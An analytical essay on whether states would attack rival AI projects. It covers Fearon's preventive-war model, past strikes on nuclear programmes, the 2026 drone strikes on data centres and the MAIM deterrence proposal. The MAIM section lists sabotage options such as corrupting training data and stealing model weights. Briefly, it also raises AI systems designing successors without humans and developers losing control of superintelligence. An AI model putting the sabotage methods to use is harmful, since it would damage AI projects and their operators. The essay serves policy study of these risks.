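Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 unit a year forever. Each values next year's share at d times this year's, where d is less than 1, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1−d) today. One state is declining. If it went to war now, it would win with probability p and then keep everything. Fighting would cause it a one-time loss of c. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen by D, and it will stay at that lower level.

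If the declining state fights now, it can expect p/(1−d) − c. If it waits, the rising state will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting next year, which is (p−D)/(1−d) − c. The most the rising state can add to soften the blow is the whole of this year's unit. The declining state therefore attacks when

p/(1−d) − c > 1 + d[(p−D)/(1−d) − c]

which rearranges to

dD/(1−d) > 1 − p + (1−d)c.

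This is Fearon's inequality with different notation. The left side is the present value of the power the state is about to lose. On the right side, 1 − p is the most the state could receive this year beyond what its current odds of winning justify, and (1−d)c is what it saves by delaying war for a year.

In a simple example, two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5) and would lose 2 from fighting whether or not it won, so fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If its chance of winning will drop by 8 percentage points by next year, fighting then will be worth 4.2 − 2 = 2.2, or 1.98 in today's terms. The rising state would have to make up the difference of 1.02 this year, but it has only 1 to give, so the declining state attacks. The threshold is a drop of about 7.8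 points. If the drop is 3 points a year instead, the rising state has to give only 0.57 in the first year and less in each year after that. The declining state can lose 24 points over eight years this way without ever having a reason to fight.

The inequality holds only if fighting next year would be worth more than nothing. A state can always give up the whole stake without a war, so its rival cannot leave it with less than zero. At a war cost of 10, fighting now is worth 5 − 10 = −5. This is worse than surrendering everything, so no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile. The prospect of nuclear retaliation has roughly this effect. The table gives the smallest one-year loss of power that would justify an attack when d is 0.9.

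| Cost of war (c) | State with an even chance of winning now | State with a 90% chance of winning now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 7.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 | No loss is large enough | 6.7 points |
| 10 | No loss is large enough | No loss is large enough |

A higher cost of war only slightly raises the loss needed to trigger an attack, until the cost is high enough to rule out an attack altogether. For the evenly matched state, this happens at a cost of 4. The stronger state attacks over smaller losses, and even when war is costlier, because it already commands most of the stake and its rival has little left to offer it.

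These numbers depend on how far ahead governments look. At a discount factor of 0.99, the stream is worth 100, so a war cost of 10 is relatively small, and a loss of 0.6 points would be enough to make the evenly matched state attack. The prospect of nuclear war rules out an attack only if the war would cost roughly the whole future value of the stake, as it plausibly would. Powell avoids this problem by assuming that war destroys a fixed fraction of the stake. For very patient states, a war that destroys a fifth of it is worth starting only over a shift of more than 25 points, and a war that destroys half is never worth starting. Both versions assume that the worst a state can get from peace is none of what is in dispute. Leaders who thought that losing meant their country's destruction would be comparing two ruinous outcomes, so the cost of war would restrain them much less.

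### What governments did about nuclear programmes

The American officers who urged preventive war against the Soviet Union had some civilian support. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a preventive war in a public speech in August 1950, and the Truman administration disavowed the speech. President Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his administration formally rejected the idea around the end of 1954. War would have been risky even during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, because the United States had few bombs in the early years and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning western Europe.

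China's programme prompted a similar debate in Washington. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson studied ways to destroy it and sounded out Moscow about joint action, without success. In September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites but also held back.

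Weaker states have been attacked. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that inspectors could visit and that Iran had damaged slightly the year before. Iraq responded by greatly enlarging its programme and switching to secret uranium enrichment, and outsiders learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild. The raid may be the reason it didn't rebuild, but so may the civil war that began less than four years later.

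Iran is the largest case. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Early American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, much of the way to weapons grade. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

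*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The prospect of retaliation by the target and the fear of international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Attacks were more likely when a government thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). Fox and colleagues reproduced the paper's figures from the original data and code.

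Most attacks also took place during ongoing wars. Before the 2025 strikes, the political science site Good Authority counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and both countries had fought Israel before. It suggested that the lack of a direct war between Israel and Iran helped explain why two former heads of Israeli intelligence did not see an Iranian bomb as a threat to Israel's existence. Israel and Iran then exchanged missile strikes in April and October 2024, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites followed within a year.

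The finding about retaliation is based on attacks against countries that could respond with conventional weapons. States also considered attacking the Soviet Union and China, which could have retaliated on a much larger scale, but did not. The table shows roughly the same pattern, in which moderate harm from an attack changes little and very severe harm decides the outcome. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons now, and they last fought each other in Korea more than seventy years ago. The nuclear record therefore suggests that neither is likely to attack the other's AI developers in peacetime, but that an attack becomes much more likely once they are at war over something else.

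### Whether AI meets the conditions

In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when a government would use force to stop a rival from reaching AGI, or to keep AGI for itself. The final version, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first corresponds to D in the inequality and the third to c. The second has no symbol because the inequality assumes that a state wins or loses a war outright, whereas an air raid may only delay the rival by a year. The fourth changes the comparison, because a government that expects to fight in any case is choosing only when to do so.

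On this account, the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect both to come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind loses ground more slowly and has time to catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), and concludes that people who warn governments about the power of AGI may be making an attack more likely, because the risk rises with how strongly leaders believe in that power.

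Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI was relatively more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. The table shows one reason why this could be right. A state with a monopoly probably has a better chance of winning, so it would attack over a smaller loss of power and accept heavier losses than a state that is behind, even though the state that is behind has more to fear.

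Fearon himself doubts that AGI could shift power enough to justify an attack on a nuclear state. Writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Either would need thousands of uncertain steps to work the first time, without a realistic test, while the other side added decoys or found new ways to deliver its bombs. North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading it very unattractive, even though it has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. If he is right, even enormous economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival, and D would be small for what states care about most, their survival. Fearon grants that AGI could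 help in fights over less vital territory, and that reciprocal fears of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous.

His argument about what AGI could do is persuasive, but governments act on their own beliefs about it. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, puts more weight on leaders' expectations than on the actual rate of progress. RAND has some evidence on this from exercises in which participants advised an imaginary president. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a scenario they ran six times. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious consideration to options that could undermine stability between the two countries. The report doesn't say how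 many participants took each view, and people in an exercise risk nothing. Like a real cabinet, though, they had to judge technical claims they had no good way of checking.

Rivals would predictably distrust a leading state's promises. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* observes that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. (Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also starts from this distrust, arrives at Fearon's commitment problem, and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

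### Why a race might invite an attack

Some American writers want the United States to race for superintelligence because they think whoever gets it first would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise for the sake of argument, but argue that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their survival, which gives them a reason to attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack. It might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have less reason to hurry. The project might stay secret, though its size makes that improbable. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but then the United States could not be confident of winning.

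The third exception best describes late 2026. Most estimates put Chinese developers some months behind, and a government that believes it can close such a gap is better off spending its money on catching up than on a war. A sudden leap by one side would end the other's confidence that it can catch up.

Timing is the weak point of the argument. An attacker has to strike before the rival has superintelligence, when the rival's nuclear weapons still work. The attack makes sense only if the attacker expects it to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a government might expect this of a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories. On the earlier figures, the decision depends heavily on the chance of escalation, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two or three. If a nuclear war is a loss of 10 and a limited strike has a one-in-five chance of causing one,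 the expected loss from the strike is 2, and an evenly matched state would attack over a shift of 8 points. If the chance is one in two, the expected loss is 5 and no shift is large enough to justify an attack.

A limited strike might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Osirak, by contrast, was a single building with a well-known purpose. The essay also argues that neither side's intelligence about the other's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

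Partial damage would not delay a rival for long either. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If a developer's supply of chips grew at that rate, destroying half of it would set the developer back about six months, assuming it could keep buying chips. The delay would be longer if the attacker also hit chip factories, which are few and slow to rebuild. But any copy of the trained weights stored elsewhere would survive. Iraq's response to the attack on its Osirak reactor also suggests that the target might rebuild with a larger, better-hidden programme.

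Even so, American analysts are considering such attacks. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might fail. If that is right, the shift in power would be slow and the case for intervening would be weak. The report also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so a government could miss the moment it had prepared for or act on a false alarm.

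### The drone strikes of March 2026

Armed forces have now attacked data centres, though not to stop anyone from developing AI. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The strikes were part of a barrage against the Gulf states in response to the American and Israeli attack that had killed Khamenei the day before, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies.

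Cloud companies divide each region into zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This protects against independent accidents, but an attacker can hit several zones at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region out of action at the same time. Banks, payment systems and delivery services lost access to their software. An unsigned account, *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, says the disruption lasted ten days or more. Structural damage, power cuts and water from the fire-suppression systems all contributed to the outage, so an attacker can stop the chips from running without destroying them.

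Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, US forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but they did not disclose whether the strikes affected them. There is no sign that the attacks slowed the training of a frontier model.

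The United States' thousands of nuclear weapons did not protect Amazon's data centres from Iran, which has none. Iran was already under heavy attack and had little left to lose by striking them. The data centres were in two small countries that had not started the war, so a government that hosts a foreign AI company may expose its territory to attack by that company's enemies. But we can infer little from this about China and the United States. Data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, unlike those in the Gulf, are out of range of cheap drones, and an attack on either great power's own soil would carry a far higher risk of escalation. Like most attacks in the earlier nuclear cases, the strikes came in the middle of a war that had begun for other reasons.

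### What the number of developers changes

The number of developers within a state can affect how suddenly power shifts between states. Under Fearon's condition, a rival has no reason to attack a state with a large, steady lead, because it loses nothing by waiting. It does have a reason if the lead is about to jump, and a merger of one country's developers could produce such a jump. If five equal companies pooled their chips for one training run, the run would have five times the compute that any of them could use alone. With compute growing fourfold a year, a single company would need about 14 months to reach that level. The real gain would be smaller, since the companies also need chips to serve their customers and more compute does not guarantee a better model, but they would also gain one another's unpublished methods.

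A merger would also make the jump visible to rivals. To combine its leading AI companies, a government would almost certainly need laws, public money and the transfer of thousands of employees. Foreign governments would take these steps as evidence that it expected AGI soon and wanted it for the state. The rival would then have a larger D to fear and know roughly when it would arrive. If the new project moved its work to a few large sites, it would also be a better target, which is why Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centres. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues also treat the degree of centralisation as crucial to how AGI would affect the balance between states.

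A merger could also make an attack less likely. The underlying problem is that a rising state cannot make a believable promise, and a government with one project may be better placed to make one than a government with five competing companies. It could admit foreign inspectors to a single organisation, or agree to cap its training runs, without worrying that a domestic competitor would carry on regardless. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit or give away some of its new strength if that averts an attack. The effect of a merger on the risk of war therefore depends on whether the government uses it to speed up development or to make a deal. Governments that merge companies to win a race will probably use the merger to speed up.

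Spreading frontier AI to more states narrows the gaps between them, so that no single advance threatens to leave the others helpless. It also makes a single attack less useful. A state trying to preserve its monopoly needs one successful strike if it has one close follower but four if it has four, and the war that follows the first strike would weaken it against the other three.

But the number of pairs also grows faster than the number of states, as it did with nuclear arsenals. Two states form one pair and five form ten (n states form n(n − 1)/2), and in each pair one side may be overtaking the other. If every pair had the same yearly risk of a preventive attack, that risk would have to be a tenth as high with five states as with two for the overall danger to be the same.

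Which states develop frontier AI may matter more than how many do, because many pairs of states are hardly dangerous at all. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results suggest counting mainly the pairs with a history of violence or a serious fear of it. If the United States, Britain and France had frontier AI on one side and China and Russia had it on the other, only six of the ten pairs would include a state from each side. Adding Britain to a world that already had the United States and China would create one new pair that matters, while adding Russia might create two, depending on its relations with China, which have varied since 1969.

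## Whether rival AI powers can deter one another

Sagan's second requirement is that both sides could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Nuclear weapons meet it unusually well because enough of them survive a first strike to do terrible damage, each government has a fair idea of what the other holds, and neither could mistake a nuclear explosion on its own soil, the act that calls for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add some less obvious conditions in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*: the victim can tell who attacked, its retaliation will almost certainly get through, the weapons are very unlikely to launch themselves, and both governments understand all this in advance.

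AI has no good equivalent of the submarine that survives an attack and can strike back. A state could hide copies of its model weights and some spare data centres so that its AI programme would outlast an attack. But a submarine's missiles are mainly useful for retaliation, so a rival that doesn't plan to attack can tolerate them, whereas a hidden AI programme keeps improving, which is what the rival feared. Retaliation for an attack on AI would therefore have to come by other means, such as cyberattacks, conventional missiles or, ultimately, nuclear weapons. The United States and China already have all of these, so their second-strike capability in an AI race is mostly the one they have now, provided AI can't disarm it.

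AI progress is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet test in 1949. Training a model releases no such particles. It is also a legal, everyday activity, so it is unclear what a government would be punishing.

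### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They start from the idea that a rival's superintelligence endangers a state whether or not the rival can control it, since the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

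Under MAIM, intelligence agencies watch foreign AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy could get into most companies with one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The main warning sign is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

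A state that sees such a project can respond at several levels of severity:

1. Espionage, such as reading the developer's messages and breaking into its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage. The attacker steals weights, corrupts training data or makes chips fail more often, so that the finished model is mediocre. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, which helps to hide the attack.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power stations that supply them.
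4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres or threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint because a government that expects to lose its project has little reason to start it. Protecting a large data centre by building it deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They think this mutual vulnerability already exists and could postpone superintelligence, though they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

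To keep deterrence stable, they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Such an agreement would follow the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and opening them to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether the operator was keeping the rules.

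Mutual assured destruction deters by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to attack before the feared harm occurs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025, accept the distinction. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and say it shouldn't be judged by the standards of retaliation.

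The difference affects how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose winning the race is worth V to a government, the project costs c, and stopping is worth nothing either way. Sabotage succeeds with probability s, and the rival then inflicts an additional punishment, L. The government goes ahead if

(1 − s)V − sL − c > 0,

which means that s must be below (V − c)/(V + L).

If V is 100, c is 10 and sabotage only destroys the project, the government should go ahead unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. If the government would also suffer a punishment of 100, a 45 per cent chance is enough to deter it. If the punishment is 900, roughly the nuclear case, 9 per cent is enough. A threat of retaliation can therefore work even when it will probably not be carried out, but a threat only to wreck the project has to be close to certain.

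Three RAND researchers similarly objected that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and other states could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could delay a determined rival, which is a weaker result than deterring it.

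### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM depends on governments noticing a dangerous project while they can still stop it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives reasons to doubt that they can. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its makers had needed so little computing power. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also be stealing its methods.

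Missing a rival's bid for dominance would be dangerous, and so would a false alarm. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. If a rival made a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20, there would be 10 bids in 200 years. Intelligence agencies that detected 90 per cent of bids, but raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years, would raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones over that period. Only about a third of their alarms would be genuine.

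Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections, which would give everyone better information. That may be right in the long run, but the regime would still be most prone to error at the start, before inspections began.

Critics also object that AI development has no clear threshold at which to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", since a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier proposal than MAIM has the same difficulty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called for a moratorium on frontier AI that states would enforce, if necessary, by bombing rogue data centres. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),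 points out that such proposals assume there is some stage of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt.

Hendrycks and Khoja identify that stage as intelligence recursion. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, while David Abecassis of MIRI argues that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

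This example shows that a government can be vague about how it will respond to an event, but not that it can be vague about whether the event has happened. If the American power grid failed, everyone would know, but a move from AI-assisted research to fully autonomous research could happen inside a company without any outward sign. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much of the company's progress came from AI. A foreign government would have to judge from outside when the remaining human contribution had become too small to matter.

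### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A government that sabotaged a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would take a large risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. In that case, fear of American retaliation would deter Chinese sabotage, and the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain the American project.

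Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Governments could start with minor interference and increase it gradually, which would show they were serious without immediately risking war. Ideas about what is acceptable can also change. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930.

A MAIM threat of minor interference is easier to believe than one of a missile strike, but the interference would also do less to slow a rival. A hacker who spoils one training run may delay the developer by a few weeks, and the developer can try again from a saved copy. The attacks that could delay a large national programme for years are mostly ones a cautious government would be afraid to make.

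Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for deterrence into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. Lowering each estimate by ten points reduces the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument becomes doubtful when it depends on several uncertain events.

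A developer could also make its project harder to hit by moving it underground or spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the developer would fall behind. Data centres are large, hot and easy to find, and disruption at a few bottlenecks in the chip supply chain could stop deliveries for months or years. If a state protected its project anyway, its rivals would take this as a sign of hostile intent.

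But developers also have an innocent reason for good security, which is to keep out criminals and terrorists. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want developers to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because foreign governments need to be able to spy on and sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong protection against terrorists, so they need security that stops a terrorist group but not a major intelligence service. That may be possible today, but it will become harder if AI makes ordinary hackers as capable as the best state agencies.

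### Punishment, protection and reassurance

States have other ways to prevent attacks on their AI projects. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, divides them into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial works by making a potential attacker expect to fail, punishment by making it fear the response, and reassurance by convincing it that peace is good enough.

Denial means hiding, defending and hardening targets, and keeping spares. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat. But the defender has to pay for these measures in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters only if attacking is expensive. A government that can try a cyberattack cheaply and secretly may keep trying even if most attempts fail.

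Threatening to punish an attacker costs less up front, and the United States and China already have forces that could carry out the threat. But the threat has to be believable and severe enough. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it would gladly accept damage to its own weaker programme in order to damage the stronger one. The victim must also know whom to punish. A government could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to hide its role in a cyberattack or an assassination.

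Reassurance makes a rival's situation tolerable enough that it doesn't feel driven to attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war because its leaders thought the alternative was hopeless. To reassure China, the United States could share some technology or be more open about its plans. China might also prefer to let American companies pay for the early research and then copy their results, in which case sabotage would hurt its own interests. Promises are easily broken, though, and Mueller warns that existing suspicions change slowly.

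These methods can interfere with one another. A country can't reassure its rivals by leaving its AI projects vulnerable and also make those projects as safe as possible. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it makes the other side stronger. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks to better tools for tracing cyberattacks and to spare capacity, which is costly but doesn't threaten anyone.

RAND has since developed the defensive approach further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry. To "ride out" a nuclear attack meant to absorb it and still be able to respond. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim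 is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible.

Mazarr's proposal is similar but adds formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects, and protection for society as a whole, including power grids and computer networks. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so he doesn't expect either country to become helpless suddenly.

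Resilience handles false alarms better than MAIM does, because a government that can survive being wrong about its rival has time to wait for more evidence, whereas under MAIM it has a reason to act early. But resilience doesn't slow a race. If the greatest danger is that some developer will build a system it can't control, well-protected projects on both sides could make things worse, because neither government could stop the other's. Which approach is better therefore depends partly on whether war or loss of control is more likely.

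### Whether AGI would end nuclear deterrence

Both approaches assume that nuclear weapons will still restrain the great powers. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the stakes of the AI race depend largely on whether they will. If nuclear deterrence lasts, a state with the best AI will still have to treat its nuclear rivals with care. If it fails, one state could dictate to all the others.

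Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to last. Destroying every weapon at once would be very difficult, he argues, and a threatened state could adapt in many ways. It could cut the electronic links that a hacker might use, or hide submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of an enemy navy. It could also use weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Poseidon, the very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is already developing. In the worst case, it could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the systems recovered.

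Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. Superior AI would help a state fight a conventional war but would not help it much in a nuclear crisis.

Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) is less certain. They take seriously the possibility that AI could find hidden weapons and disable them with swarms of small drones, but they give reasons for doubt. Warheads and submarines are fairly simple machines that nobody can hack directly, and seawater limits what any sensor can detect. They worry most about how a government would behave if it feared losing its deterrent. It might let more officers order a launch, in case assassins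 killed the president, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Such measures could preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war much more likely.

Even a working deterrent would protect only what a state would risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib therefore think a country far ahead in AI might win one proxy war after another without attacking a nuclear rival's own territory.

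Pimpale (2026) makes the stronger case against Fearon in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any missiles that survived. The other country could build more missiles, but each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it.

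Pimpale's figures don't quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. He supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require everything else, including materials, welding and assembly, to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to costs, but he gives no comparable figures.

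A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation, as a rough calculation shows. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 400 warheads, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 2 per cent. Interceptors that stopped nine out of ten of the surviving warheads would raise its chance of escaping retaliation to 67 per cent, which shows why Pimpale puts so much weight on missile defence. There would still be a one-in-three chance of at least one warhead getting through. The calculation also leaves out errors that would affect many warheads at once. For example, one wrong assumption about how to track submarines could leave a hundred warheads intact.

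Fearon has the better argument for now. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on a discussion forum, replies that nuclear weapons only buy time and that a state without comparable AI will eventually fall too far behind to protect its arsenal. That could prove true over decades if one country kept a very large lead, but a country only some months behind would have time to respond. The more immediate danger, which Pimpale and Goldstein and Salib all describe, is that governments that merely fear a disarming strike will build more weapons and keep them ready to fire at shorter notice.

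### One, two or many AI powers

Other states could still deter a single AI power by threatening it with nuclear weapons or trying to sabotage its projects. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to do so, because it has less hope of catching up. But rivals without advanced AI would find it hard to judge the leader's progress and increasingly hard to enter its computer networks, so their ability to sabotage it would probably weaken when they most needed it.

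Deterrence is simplest between two AI powers, because each government has only one main rival to watch and warn. If someone corrupts an American training run, for example, China is the obvious suspect. Waltz preferred a world with two great powers for a similar reason. But if one power makes a bid for dominance, only its rival is likely to oppose it, and that rival may hesitate.

A bid for dominance is riskier when there are more AI powers, because any of them might decide to stop it. More powers also create more opportunities for mistakes, since each government has to judge the progress of every other. Two powers have to make 2 such judgements, and five have to make 20. For illustration, the table uses a 30 per cent chance that each rival would act against a real bid, and a 2 per cent yearly chance that each government has a serious false alarm about each of the others.

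| AI powers | Chance that at least one rival acts against a real bid | Yearly chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 33% |

The middle column is probably too optimistic for large groups of powers. Every rival benefits if someone stops the leader, but whoever does so faces retaliation, so each may wait for another to act. The 30 per cent figure would then fall as the number of powers grew, while nothing similar limits the false alarms.

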